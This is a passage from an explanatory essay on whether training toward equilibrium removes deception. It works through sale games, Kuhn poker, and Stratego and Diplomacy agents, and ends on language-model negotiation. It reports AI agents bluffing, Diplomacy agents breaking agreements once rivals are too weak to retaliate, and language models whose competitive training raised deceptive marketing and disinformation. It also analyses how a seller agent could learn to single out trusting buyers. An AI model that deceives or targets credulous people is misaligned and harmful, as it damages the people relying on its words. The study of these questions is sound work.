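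Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection against flashing. Once the light carried little information, other robots responded to it less, so flashing near food did less harm to the robot that flashed. Selection then weakened until random mutations could balance it. The data support this explanation only partly, because in only 11 of the 20 populations was selection significantly stronger when robots responded more to the light.

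The robots were hiding information, not giving false information, but a similar balance can keep lies and credulity alive in the sale game. Let x be the share of sellers who call every item good, while the rest are honest. Let y be the share of buyers who are credulous, while the rest never buy. With the form of replicator dynamics that Huttegger and colleagues use for populations with mutation, the shares change at the rates

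dx/dt = 0.6y · x(1 − x) + μ(1 − 2x),

dy/dt = (0.4 − 0.6x) · y(1 − y) + μ(1 − 2y),

where μ is the mutation rate in both populations. The term 0.6y is the exploitation gain, and 0.4 − 0.6x is what a credulous buyer earns per item.

For small μ, the two populations settle where about 85 percent of sellers lie and the share of credulous buyers is about nine times μ. If μ is 0.001, just under 1 percent of buyers are credulous, and lying earns about 0.0055 more per item than honesty, instead of 0.6, so learning has removed more than 99 percent of the profit from deception. Halving the mutation rate halves the remaining profit but leaves the share of liars almost unchanged.

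## Misrepresentation that remains in equilibrium

The fourth premise, that no speaker profits by misleading at an equilibrium, does not imply that misleading stops, because a speaker that gains nothing by misleading also gains nothing by giving it up. In the evolving market described above, about 85 percent of sellers still lied after learning had removed almost all the profit. Those lies were left over from when lying was profitable. In other games, misrepresentation helps maintain the equilibrium, and if it disappeared, it would become profitable again.

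At equilibrium, a player uses only actions that earn the most possible against the other players' strategies. If it sometimes misleads and sometimes doesn't in the same situation, both choices must earn the same. So a speaker can keep misleading at a stable rate without earning extra profit from it.

### Bluffing with the worst card

In 1950, the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a tiny version of poker whose arithmetic is easy to follow. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. The first player either bets another chip or checks (passes without betting). After a bet, the second player can call by matching it, or fold and lose the pot. After a check, the second player can also check, or can bet, and the first player must then call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. A player wins or loses two chips if someone calls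 a bet, and one chip otherwise.

A jack loses every comparison, so its holder can win only if the other player folds. Betting with it is a bluff.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper about a poker agent that learns to exploit weak opponents, lists a family of equilibria for this game. The first player opens with a bet on the jack with some probability α between 0 and 1/3, on the king with probability 3α, and never on the queen. When the second player faces a bet, it calls with the king, calls with the queen one time in three, and folds the jack.

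Suppose the first player holds the jack. If it checks, it loses one chip, whether the players compare cards or it folds to a bet. If it bluffs, the opponent is equally likely to hold the king or the queen, and the average result is

½ × (−2) + ½ × (⅓ × (−2) + ⅔ × 1) = −1.

The first player earns the same by bluffing as by checking, so it gains nothing by misleading this opponent. Yet in some equilibria it bluffs with up to a third of its jacks.

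Against an opponent who always folds the queen, the bluff averages ½ × (−2) + ½ × 1 = −0.5, which is half a chip better than checking. An opponent who learns to call with a queen one time in three removes that profit completely, as the second and third premises imply, but doesn't eliminate the bluffs.

The opponent also understands the odds and cannot do better. A player who holds the queen and faces a bet knows that the bettor has either the jack or the king. Since the first player bets kings three times as often as jacks, one such bet in four is a bluff. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two otherwise, for an average of −1, the same as folding.

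In one of these equilibria, where α is zero, the first player never bluffs, but only because it never opens with a bet, even when it holds the king. The second player bluffs in every equilibrium, betting the jack a third of the time after the first player checks. If it stopped, it would bet after a check only when it held the king, so the first player would fold every queen to that bet, and bluffing would become profitable again. Two players who began by betting only on good cards would therefore learn to bluff as they approached equilibrium.

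Ganzfried (2021), in *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games*, also points out the opposite misrepresentation, in which the first player checks with the king to set a trap. Against the equilibrium opponent, the first player averages 7/6 of a chip with the king whether they bet or check, so the trap earns nothing extra. Over all hands, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip in every equilibrium of the family, however often they bluff.

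### Bluffs in Stratego

Agents trained on much larger games bluff too. In the board game Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where enemy pieces stand but not their ranks. When two pieces meet, both players see the ranks and the weaker piece usually leaves the board. The Spy is the weakest piece that can move, but it captures the 10, the highest rank, if it attacks.

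DeepNash, a Stratego agent, was trained by self-play only to find an equilibrium policy, with a penalty that prevents cycling during learning. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that it won 42 of 50 ranked games against expert human players on an online platform, and at least 97 percent of its games against each of eight older programs.

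In one game against a human, DeepNash chased an 8 with a Scout, a piece of rank 2, as if the Scout were its 10. The opponent brought up the Spy to capture the supposed 10 and lost the Spy. In another game, DeepNash moved its real 10 so openly that the opponent took the move for a bluff, attacked with an 8 and lost it. DeepNash also once left a 6 uncaptured, probably because capturing it would have revealed its 9.

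Perolat and colleagues caution that words such as "deception" describe how a human observer might naturally interpret these moves. The reward included no term for the opponent's beliefs. But the moves fit the definition of misrepresentation used here, which doesn't depend on intentions.

The examples of DeepNash bluffing are hand-picked, and the bluffs made a profit against people, who were not playing best responses. They are good evidence that training aimed at equilibrium produces bluffing, but weak evidence about whether the bluffs would break even against an equally well-trained opponent. DeepNash may also have been some way from equilibrium, since the best human players could still beat it.

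A newer agent has overtaken those players. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, an agent trained by self-play for a few thousand dollars. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew the agent would not adapt and had three weeks to look for weaknesses in it.

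Sokota and colleagues report that strong play in Stratego requires a lot of randomness, and that their agent often became easy to exploit when training made it predictable too quickly. They say Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side, calls for more bluffing and "sandbagging", or making a strong position look weak. Their Barrage agent won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. Bluffing therefore seems to be part of strong play, rather than something more training would remove.

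Agents do not always discover useful deception by themselves. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) built a game in which a lone attacker has to hide its role from the other players. They gave some attackers a small bonus for actions likely to mislead others about that role, and those attackers performed better. Ordinary training had apparently stopped short of an equilibrium, since attackers could still gain by misleading the other players.

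### When each lie has a cost

In the basic sale game, lying carries no penalty, and no trade occurs at equilibrium. Now suppose each false statement lowers the seller's payoff by c, where c is between 0 and 1. For example, the company training the seller might subtract c from the seller's reward each time.

As before, 40 percent of items are good, a sale earns the seller 1, and the buyer gains 1 on a good item and loses 1 on a bad one. Sellers describe every good item as good, and they also describe a share r of bad items as good. Buyers accept an item described as good with probability a and decline any item described as bad.

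Sellers cannot always be honest at equilibrium. If they were, buyers would accept every "good", and a lie would net 1 − c. They cannot always lie either, because buyers would then decline everything and each lie would cost c for nothing. Sellers of bad items must therefore sometimes lie and sometimes tell the truth, which requires the two to earn the same:

a − c = 0, so a = c.

Buyers must in turn be willing both to accept and to decline, so a purchase has to break even:

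0.4 − 0.6r = 0, so r = 2/3.

In equilibrium, sellers of bad items lie two thirds of the time, buyers accept "good" with probability c, and lying yields zero net profit on average. Half of all "good" claims are false. The no-trade equilibrium no longer exists, because if buyers never bought, no seller would pay to lie, so "good" would be reliable and buyers would start buying again.

The rate of lying does not depend on the penalty for a false claim, c, unless c exceeds 1, the full value of a sale, in which case lying stops. If c rises from 0.1 to 0.9, buyers go from accepting one claim in ten to accepting nine in ten, but sellers lie as often as before. The higher penalty makes buyers more willing to believe claims, which raises the expected gain from lying enough to offset the penalty. A company that raised its penalty from a tenth of the value of a sale to half would therefore increase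 trade without reducing lying.

Even though lying earns zero profit at equilibrium, buyers' responses keep the lying rate from drifting freely. If sellers became a little more honest, buyers would accept more often, and lying would be profitable until the rate had risen back. Learners may circle the equilibrium instead of settling on it, like the exaggerating speakers whose messages kept changing. Lying then brings a profit in some periods and a loss in others.

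### A few credulous buyers

Suppose next that a share q of buyers believe every claim, and that sellers cannot tell them from the sophisticated buyers, who best-respond. If q is smaller than c, the sophisticated buyers accept with probability x, where

q + (1 − q)x = c, so x = (c − q) / (1 − q).

With c at 0.5 and one buyer in five credulous, sophisticated buyers accept 37.5 percent of "good" claims instead of 50 percent. This keeps the overall acceptance rate at 0.5, so lying still nets zero and sellers still lie two thirds of the time. At that rate of lying a purchase is a fair bet, so credulous buyers also break even, but only because sophisticated buyers are more cautious.

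The sophisticated buyers only have to notice when sellers lie about more than two thirds of bad items, and then buy less until the rate falls. They do not need to know how many credulous buyers there are.

This protection fails when q exceeds c. Even if every sophisticated buyer refuses to buy, a lie succeeds with probability q and earns q − c on average, so every seller of a bad item lies. The exploitation gain is 0.6(q − c) per item, and credulous buyers lose an average of 0.2 per item. As c approaches zero, the gain approaches 0.6q, the earlier result for cheap talk.

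It also fails if sellers can recognise credulous buyers. A seller that could recognise them from a few lines of conversation would lie to them every time and net 1 − c on each bad item, however rare such buyers were.

Crawford found a similar division in a 2003 paper on military feints. In some cases sophisticated players make fixed choices that exploit the simple players, and are not fooled themselves. In others they randomise, which protects the simple players as well.

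In a simplified version of the earlier example, a surprise landing is again worth 1.4 at Calais and 1 at Normandy, and a landing on a defended beach is worth nothing. If every defender is sophisticated, the attacker lands at Calais 42 percent of the time and the defender guards Calais 58 percent of the time, whatever the attacker announces. Many announcements are false, but defenders ignore them.

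If no more than 42 percent of defenders believe the announcement, the others can adjust so that the attacker still finds Calais guarded 58 percent of the time. False announcements continue, but they gain the attacker nothing, and credulous defenders lose no more than anyone else. If half the defenders are credulous, the others are too few to compensate, even if they all guard Calais. The attacker announces Normandy and lands at Calais, where a surprise is worth more, and averages 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 instead of 0.58.

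This partly supports the argument about training. A few partners that never learn need not make deception profitable again if enough others do learn, speakers lose enough when caught, and speakers cannot tell which partners are easy to deceive.

### Lying, deceiving and doing damage

Some of the disagreement about whether equilibrium rules out deception is over how to define deception, and Sobel contrasts two definitions. The economists Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani call a belief false only if it conflicts with what the listener should infer from the speaker's policy. At an ordinary equilibrium listeners infer correctly, so by that definition nobody is deceived. Sobel instead compares the listener's belief with the truth about the particular case, so listeners can be deceived even when they understand the speaker's policy perfectly.

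Sobel also separates deception from two other things that a message can be:

- A *lie* is a message whose accepted meaning the speaker believes to be false. Whether the listener believes it is irrelevant.
- A message is *damaging* if another available message would have led the listener to an action that served it better.

A deceptive message, as noted earlier, leaves the listener further from the truth than another available message would have. To make this exact, let μ(· | m) be the listener's belief after message m. The message is deceptive if some other message n, which leaves the truth possible, satisfies

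μ(· | m) = p · μ(· | n) + (1 − p) · ρ,

where p is less than 1 and ρ is a belief that gives the truth no chance at all. In the sale game with a cost of lying, a buyer who hears "bad" is certain that the item is bad, while one who hears "good" thinks the chances are even. For a bad item, "good" therefore produces an equal mixture of the truth and its opposite, with p = ½. The claim is a lie, it is deceptive, and it is damaging whenever the buyer accepts.

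Misrepresentation can earn more than honesty even when it deceives no one. Suppose a referee rates a job candidate and earns 1 for every point by which the employer's estimate goes up, but loses d²/4 for exaggerating by d points. The referee gains by exaggerating more until d reaches 2, so every referee adds two points and every employer subtracts two. The employers' estimates are therefore correct, even though every rating is inflated. A referee who gave an honest rating would avoid the loss of 1, but the employer would still subtract two points, leaving the referee 1 worse off overall.

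Players can also deceive without lying. A poker bet suggests something about a player's hand, but it has no literal meaning that could be false. Sobel still regards poker as the standard example of bluffing, and notes that a speaker who randomises at the equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is nearly always bluffing.

| Case at equilibrium | Is there a lie? | Is a listener deceived? | Does it pay more than honesty? |
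|---|---|---|---|
| Sale game, no cost of lying, buyers never buy | Yes | No | No |
| Betting the jack in Kuhn poker | No | Yes, if holding the queen | No |
| Sale game with a cost of lying | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inflated references | Yes | No | Yes |
| Market with few damaged cars, where buyers trust "sound" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth premise concerns only the last column. It fails in two of the five cases, and listeners are deceived in two of the three where it holds. Counting false statements would be no better a guide to deception, because Sobel shows that swapping which words the speaker uses can turn any informative equilibrium of a cheap-talk game into one in which the speaker lies and the listener learns exactly as much.

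### Fooled in the single case but not on average

A defender of the argument can accept all of this and reply that expected misrepresentation does little harm. A buyer who hears "good" and thinks the chances are even is right. By the listener's guarantee, the buyer does at least as well on average as it would by ignoring the seller. And if a lie earns no more than the truth, the reward no longer selects for liars, which is all the argument was meant to show.

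Sobel gives this reply some support. A rational listener is not deceived "on average", and it may even prefer an equilibrium with some damaging messages to one with none. Consider the game in which the speaker wants the listener's action to exceed a number between 0 and 1, here by a bias of 0.1, and all numbers are equally likely. In the most informative equilibrium, the speaker says only whether the number is above or below 0.3, and the listener chooses 0.65 or 0.15 respectively.

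If the number is 0.35, the speaker wants an action of 0.45. It says "above", and the listener chooses 0.65, which is 0.30 too high. If the speaker had said "below", the listener would have chosen 0.15, which is only 0.20 too low. Whenever the number lies between 0.3 and 0.4, the true statement leads to a worse action for the listener than the false one would. The listener still benefits from listening, because its average loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it ignored the speaker.

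Individual listeners still act on false messages. In a sale game with 100 items and c at 0.5, sellers call 40 of the 60 bad items good. Buyers accept 20 of those 40, along with 20 items that really are good. Gains and losses cancel, but 20 buyers own something they would have declined if the seller had told the truth. An agent that makes thousands of purchases can treat this as a running expense, but a person who buys one car cannot.

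In Kuhn poker, when the first player bluffs with the jack instead of checking, an opponent with the queen does one chip worse on average, and an opponent with the king does one chip better. The gain and loss cancel out, so the bluff doesn't change the opponent's overall average. If the two cards belonged to different people, the gain and loss would still cancel out across them, but one person's gain would not make up for the loss to the person with the queen.

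The comparison behind "on average" also uses a low baseline, because a buyer who ignores the seller earns nothing. If sellers were honest and buyers believed them, buyers would earn 0.4 per item. For any c below 1, buyers lose that entire benefit even if their expectations are perfectly accurate. The averages also exclude people outside the game who rely on the claim.

The reply is strongest as a claim about incentives, since at these equilibria a company's agent earns no extra reward for lying. But the company would be wrong to conclude that its agent has stopped lying. To test for honesty, it would have to compare what the agent says with what the agent knows, rather than check whether lies are profitable.

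## Several equilibria, many players and listeners from outside the training group

A player who bluffs and an opponent who expects bluffs have policies from the same equilibrium, so each policy is a best response to the other. Agents that trained separately may have learned policies from different equilibria, and both can then do badly when they meet.

Two-player zero-sum games do not have this problem, because a policy from one equilibrium is still a best response to the opponent's policy from another. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues point out in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* that an agent can therefore work out its policy in advance, without knowing whom it will face.

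Other games lack this property, even when nobody has a reason to lie. In a modified sale game, the seller and the buyer each gain 1 when a good item is sold and each lose 1 when a bad one is sold. As before, 40 percent of items are good. The seller can send signal A or signal B, and neither has a meaning yet. If the seller sends A for good items and B for bad ones, and the buyer buys only when it sees A, each earns 0.4 on average. The opposite code works equally well. There is also a babbling equilibrium, in which the buyer never buys and both earn nothing.

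Suppose a seller who learned one code meets a buyer who learned the other. The buyer takes every bad item and declines every good one, so each averages −0.6, which is worse than either would have done with a partner who ignored them.

### Learning rules that cannot always succeed

Outside zero-sum games, training may also fail to reach any equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no smooth, deterministic, *uncoupled* learning rule can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one. A rule is uncoupled if a player reacts to its own payoffs and to what the others do, but not to the others' payoffs. Most training works this way, since the seller's updates depend on the seller's reward and not on the buyer's.

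One of their examples has three players in a circle, who each choose heads or tails and earn 1 for differing from the next player. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses with equal odds. If player 3 instead earns slightly more for one kind of mismatch than for the other, player 1 must choose heads with a probability slightly different from one half to keep player 3 indifferent. Players 2 and 3 still use equal odds.

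A rule that always converges must settle at this new equilibrium. But player 1's rule does not depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stop adjusting at that point in the original game, even though it is not an equilibrium there. This reasoning applies to every probability near one half. So when the other two players use equal odds, player 1 does not move back toward one half, and the same holds for each of the others. Hart and Mas-Colell show that the equilibrium cannot be stable without such a correction.

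This result doesn't apply to two-player zero-sum games, because each player can work out the other's payoffs from their own. In a later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell found uncoupled search procedures that succeed by using randomness and memory. If a game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, players who experiment at random can find it by remembering only the last two rounds.

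*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) allows learning rules that use every player's payoffs, and presents a game in which none works. The game has two players with three moves each, and its equilibria form a closed loop. To work, a rule must stay put at every equilibrium and make steady progress toward the loop from everywhere else. No continuous rule can do both, because it would have to shrink the space of all possible policies, which has no hole, onto a loop, which has one. An earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), also covers approximate equilibria. In some games, convergence fails even if being within about 0.09 of equilibrium counts as success, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1.

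Loops of equilibria are rare, however. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that convergent rules exist for almost all games. One such rule picks an equilibrium and moves straight toward it, but computing a single step is as hard as finding the equilibrium. They conjecture that no rule with easily computed steps converges in every game, unless finding Nash equilibria is much easier than computer scientists believe.

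These results concern the worst case and exclude the random exploration that reinforcement learning relies on, so they do not show that training will fail in any particular negotiation. Condorelli and Furlan's two learners did come close to equilibrium. But no general theorem establishes the third premise, so it needs evidence from each new game.

### What learning without regret guarantees

A weaker guarantee holds in every finite game. A player's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by using the single best fixed policy throughout. Many learning rules make average regret shrink to zero. If all players use such rules, their record of play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain, on average, by committing in advance to a fixed policy. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025)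 shows that after T rounds, this average gain is at most the largest total regret of any player, divided by T.

This guarantee is useful to a listener. In the original sale game, the fixed policy "never buy" earns 0, so a buyer without regret averages at least 0 over its training, even if no player's policy ever settles.

It does much less to limit the speaker's profit. Suppose the seller and buyer swap the meanings of "good" and "bad" every day. On odd days, the seller says "good" for every good item and half of the bad ones, and the buyer buys whatever the seller calls good. On even days, the seller says "bad" for those items instead, and the buyer buys whatever the seller calls bad. The seller averages 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 and the buyer averages 0.1. A seller who stuck to any fixed policy would make a sale half the time and earn 0.5. A buyer who stuck to a fixed policy would find the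 messages useless and earn at most 0.

Neither player has any regret, yet the exploitation gain is 0.6 every day, the same as against a credulous buyer. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such a neat alternation, but the guarantee does not rule it out. The alternation works only because the two players change codes together. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that a coarse correlated equilibrium in which players act independently is a Nash equilibrium.

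The guarantee can be even weaker. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) constructs games in which the regret of specially chosen learners quickly falls to zero, while every player in every round makes a move that is worse than some alternative no matter what the others do.

### Diplomacy without talking

The board game Diplomacy shows how much the choice of equilibrium can matter. Seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and a player wins by holding 18. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. Because all units are equally strong, a player usually needs another player's support to advance. The players' scores always add up to the same total, but the guarantees this gives in two-player games don't hold with seven players, since two players can gain together while a third loses.

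In "no-press" Diplomacy, players cannot talk, so they must coordinate through their moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA for this game entirely by self-play, without human games. They compared it with SearchBot, an earlier agent that had learned from human games, and with another of their own agents, which started from human play and improved by self-play. In each test, one agent played against six copies of another. An agent as good as its opponents would score 14.3 percent.

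| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Agent started from human play | 2.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among human-like players, but those players did very badly among copies of DORA. Even agents from two runs of the same method did badly against each other, and Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the runs reached different equilibria. An order to support another player's attack works only if it matches that attack exactly, so an agent with different habits neither gives nor receives useful support.

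The scores do not prove this explanation, because agents that had merely overfitted to their training partners, without reaching any equilibrium, would also do badly with strangers. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players, but a new opponent trained specifically against it won 90.5 percent of games, so it was far from equilibrium even there. Under either explanation, good results among copies of an agent give a company deploying it little evidence of how it will do with people.

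### Tying agents to human play

The same research group then looked for a way to keep self-play close to human habits. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue that self-play would not be sufficient in games involving cooperation, even with unlimited computing power. Their clearest example is that agents inventing their own language would almost certainly not arrive at English.

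Their agent, Diplodocus, learned by self-play in which each player i maximised

uᵢ(π) − λ · KL(πᵢ, τᵢ),

where uᵢ(π) is the player's payoff and τᵢ is a policy that imitates human players. The pull toward τᵢ works as in magnetic mirror descent, with λ setting its strength. During training, the players' values of λ varied, so that Diplodocus learned to expect a mixture of types. It then used a small λ itself, which left it freer to pursue reward.

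Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people, placing one agent among six people each time. Two versions of Diplodocus scored 27 and 26 percent, DORA scored 13 percent, and an agent trained as a best response to fixed imitations of human players scored 23 percent. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so Diplodocus clearly outscored DORA but not the best-response agent. The gap between Diplodocus and the best-response agent was clearer in a larger set of games among programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29 and 28 percent and the best-response agent scored 18. The researchers think the best-response agent had overfitted to the imitations, which made bad mistakes more often than real people do.

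Tying training to human play can leave deception profitable. If people tend to believe what they read, a simulated listener tied to human behavior will keep some of that trust, as the buyer with the trusting magnet did. A speaker that trains with such listeners can still profit by misleading them. Without the tie, the listeners may learn to be sceptical but stop resembling people. No-press Diplomacy has no messages, so these experiments do not show how large the effect would be in conversation. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) examines Cicero, a later Diplomacy agent that negotiates with people in words.

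### Agents that break agreements

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, gave Diplomacy agents a simple way to make agreements. In one version, two agents could agree not to attack each other on the next turn, and in another, on the exact moves each would make. When agents had to keep their agreements, those that negotiated won up to 1.56 times as often as silent agents in the first version and up to 2.49 times as often in the second.

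The researchers then made the agreements non-binding. Some agents, called deviators, accepted an agreement and then chose whichever move looked best, assuming the partner would keep its word. Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements. The agents that kept their agreements are credulous partners in the sense used here, because they never changed how they treated an agent that had betrayed them.

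Two kinds of defensive agent did respond. One stopped negotiating with a deviator for the rest of the game, which greatly reduced the deviator's advantage and sometimes reversed it. The other, a *sanctioning agent*, turned against the deviator. From then on it chose moves to maximise

(its own chance of winning) − (the deviator's chance of winning).

When most of the players were sanctioning agents, deviators won less often than they did.

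Finally, the researchers tuned a deviator to play against six sanctioning agents. It behaved honestly until breaking an agreement would bring a large enough immediate gain and the other players had become too weak to retaliate effectively. The researchers searched for the thresholds of gain and weakness at which the deviator won most often.

| | Agreements not to attack | Agreements on exact moves |
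|---|---|---|
| Agreements the tuned deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of first betrayal, in games with one | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of those games, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| How much more often it won than a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

These gains are relative. If every game had a winner, an advantage of 1.7 percent would mean winning about 14.5 percent of games instead of 14.3, so deception still helped, but only slightly.

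The agent won just over half of the games in which it broke an agreement. That figure exaggerates the value of betrayal, because the agent waited until its rivals were weak, when it was probably already ahead. But it also shows that counting broken promises can mislead, since an agent that keeps 99.8 percent of its agreements may break the rest when trust matters most.

These results support the idea that responsive partners shrink the profit from deception. They do not show that training would produce such partners, because Kramár and colleagues wrote the sanctioning rule and kept the underlying networks fixed. The defence also relied on two conditions that many conversations lack, including those between a used-car seller and a one-time buyer. Every betrayal became visible on the next turn, and the victim usually had many turns left to punish it.

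Sanctioning another player also reduces an agent's own chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is only near an equilibrium. In *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (2022), Bachrach and Kramár warn that cooperation may gradually erode if agents can learn to stop punishing. They suggest reputation systems or repeated games against the same opponents as possible remedies.

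### When listeners would have to change together

Listeners may all need to change their behavior at once. In the version of the sale game where four in five items are good and sellers call everything good, buyers do best by buying everything, which earns them an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per item. If they could all see who had lied and refused to deal with those sellers, sellers would earn more by being honest than by lying, and buyers would average 0.8. But a buyer who refuses alone gives up 0.6 per item and has almost no effect on what sellers earn. Training each buyer on its own purchases therefore gives it no reason to start a boycott.

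*Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) studied the same difficulty in games between teams. In one example, two teams of two play rock-paper-scissors, and each player chooses 0 or 1. The team plays rock if both choose 0, scissors if both choose 1, and paper if they differ. Suppose all four players choose 1, so both teams play scissors. If only one player switches, that player's team plays paper and loses, but if both teammates switch, they play rock and win.

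Self-play and fictitious self-play both got stuck at scissors because they adjusted each player separately. No player could gain by switching alone, so this was a Nash equilibrium, but an opposing team could easily exploit it. In a related game with larger teams, Xu and colleagues proved that a broad class of self-play methods is likely to get stuck when it starts from random policies. The chance of avoiding this shrinks exponentially with team size.

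*Fictitious cross-play* trains a main team against itself, its past versions and a separate population of opponents. These opponents train against frozen copies of the main team. Because the frozen copies don't adapt, the opponents face a purely cooperative problem and more easily discover coordinated moves. The main team then has to learn to resist those moves.

In a simulated battle between teams of three, self-play produced teams that stayed at the edge of the map, since a player who advanced alone would face three enemies. Self-play had an estimated exploitability of 28.66, and the best previous method had 21.21. Fictitious cross-play reduced this to 10.62, and its teams learned to wait and then attack together.

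The method assumes that teammates share a reward, which competing buyers do not. A company that wanted buyers to boycott dishonest sellers would have to reward the buyers as a group or build the boycott into the market's rules.

### Listeners who were never trained

An agent that leaves training will meet people who had no part in it. Suppose such a person buys everything a seller calls good. If a good item is worth g to this buyer, a bad one costs l, and the seller lies about a share r of bad items, the buyer averages

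0.4g − 0.6rl per item.

In the basic sale game, the equilibrium seller always says "good", so r is 1. With g and l both equal to 1, the newcomer loses 0.2 on average. The trained buyers have stopped buying, but their scepticism does not help anyone else.

The newcomer does better in the version where each lie lowers the seller's payoff. The seller then lies about two thirds of the bad items, and a trusting newcomer averages 0.4(g − l). A newcomer with g and l equal to 1 breaks even, as before, but one who loses 2 on a bad item averages −0.4. This is because the seller's rate of lying depends on the trained buyers' loss from a bad item, which is only 1.

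Training with some buyers who lose more on a bad item may not solve this. Suppose a lie costs the seller half the value of a sale. As long as more than half of the trained buyers lose only 1 on a bad item, those buyers buy often enough to keep lying profitable, and sellers still lie about two thirds of bad items. The buyers who lose 2 learn to stop buying. If buyers who lose 2 make up more than half of the group, their refusals make lying unprofitable, and sellers lie about only one third of bad items. A trusting newcomer who loses 2 would then break even.

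Newcomers can also lose because they read messages differently from the training group. In the earlier example of inflated job references, a new employer who takes the ratings literally will overrate every candidate by two points.

Training therefore protects the listeners who took part in it, but it protects other people only if they have similar stakes and interpret messages the same way.

### Policies that adapt to the listener

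A defender of the argument can reply that an equilibrium policy does not target credulous people. A seller that lies about two thirds of bad items lies at that rate to everyone. In the game with a penalty for lying, this policy is an improvement over the one learned from a fixed, credulous buyer, which would be to lie about every bad item. A trusting newcomer who loses 2 on a bad item would average −0.4 under the equilibrium policy and −0.8 under the other. In the basic game, which has no penalty for lying, the two kinds of training leave the newcomer equally badly off.

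The reply assumes that the seller treats every buyer alike. An agent that can adjust during a conversation might not, and very little evidence would be enough to change its behavior. When lying costs c, trained buyers accept a "good" claim with probability c, just often enough for lies and honesty to earn the same, while a credulous buyer always accepts it. A seller who thinks there is a chance w that the buyer is credulous therefore expects a lie to earn

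w + (1 − w)c − c = w(1 − c).

This is positive whenever w is above zero. If c is 0.5 and the seller thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the buyer is credulous, lying earns 0.05 more than telling the truth. The seller's best policy is then to lie every time, and the trusting newcomer again averages −0.8.

Whether an agent learns to recognise trusting partners and mislead them depends on whom it trained with. If every partner was equally sceptical, recognising trust would have earned it nothing, and it may never have learned how. A varied population can make listeners harder to fool, but it is also more likely to teach speakers this skill. For example, the saved opponents in a league may include buyers from early in training, when they were still credulous. A seller that can tell these buyers from newer ones earns more by lying to them.

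Direct evidence on this is limited. The tuned deviator in Diplomacy learned when to betray the other players, but not which of them were the most trusting. Li and Huang's poker agent comes closer because it adapts to each opponent's weaknesses, but its designers built that behavior in. A company could test whether a trained seller does the same by having it sell identical items to buyers who sound trusting and buyers who sound sceptical, then comparing how often it lies to each group.

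## How close language-model training comes to equilibrium

Most of the agents described so far started with no habits. A language model starts with training on human writing, and often with further training to be helpful, so it may tend to accept what its partner says. Each game also takes far more compute than a hand of simulated poker, so training runs are short.

Whether misleading a partner stays profitable depends first on whether the partner can learn. Some researchers use a fixed partner, such as a simulated customer or a frozen model, which cannot learn distrust. Others let one network play both roles, or train a second model as the opponent. A partner that trains can learn distrust, provided its own reward falls when it believes too much.

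### Partners that never change

In 2017 Lewis and colleagues trained small neural networks to negotiate in English over books, hats and balls. The networks first learned to imitate human negotiators. The researchers then trained one network by reinforcement learning and kept its partner frozen, because updating both made their messages drift away from human language. The learning network sometimes feigned interest in an item it did not value so that it could concede the item later. Its partner, being frozen, could not learn to detect this. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes the training as a single best-response step, the first step of fictitious play.

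Competition among speakers does not fix the problem. In the 2025 paper *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained language models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users, none of whom adapted. A 6.3 percent rise in sales came with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent gain in engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. In the sale game, too, if ten sellers compete for one credulous buyer, a seller who honestly calls an item bad only loses the sale to a rival.

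### One network in both roles

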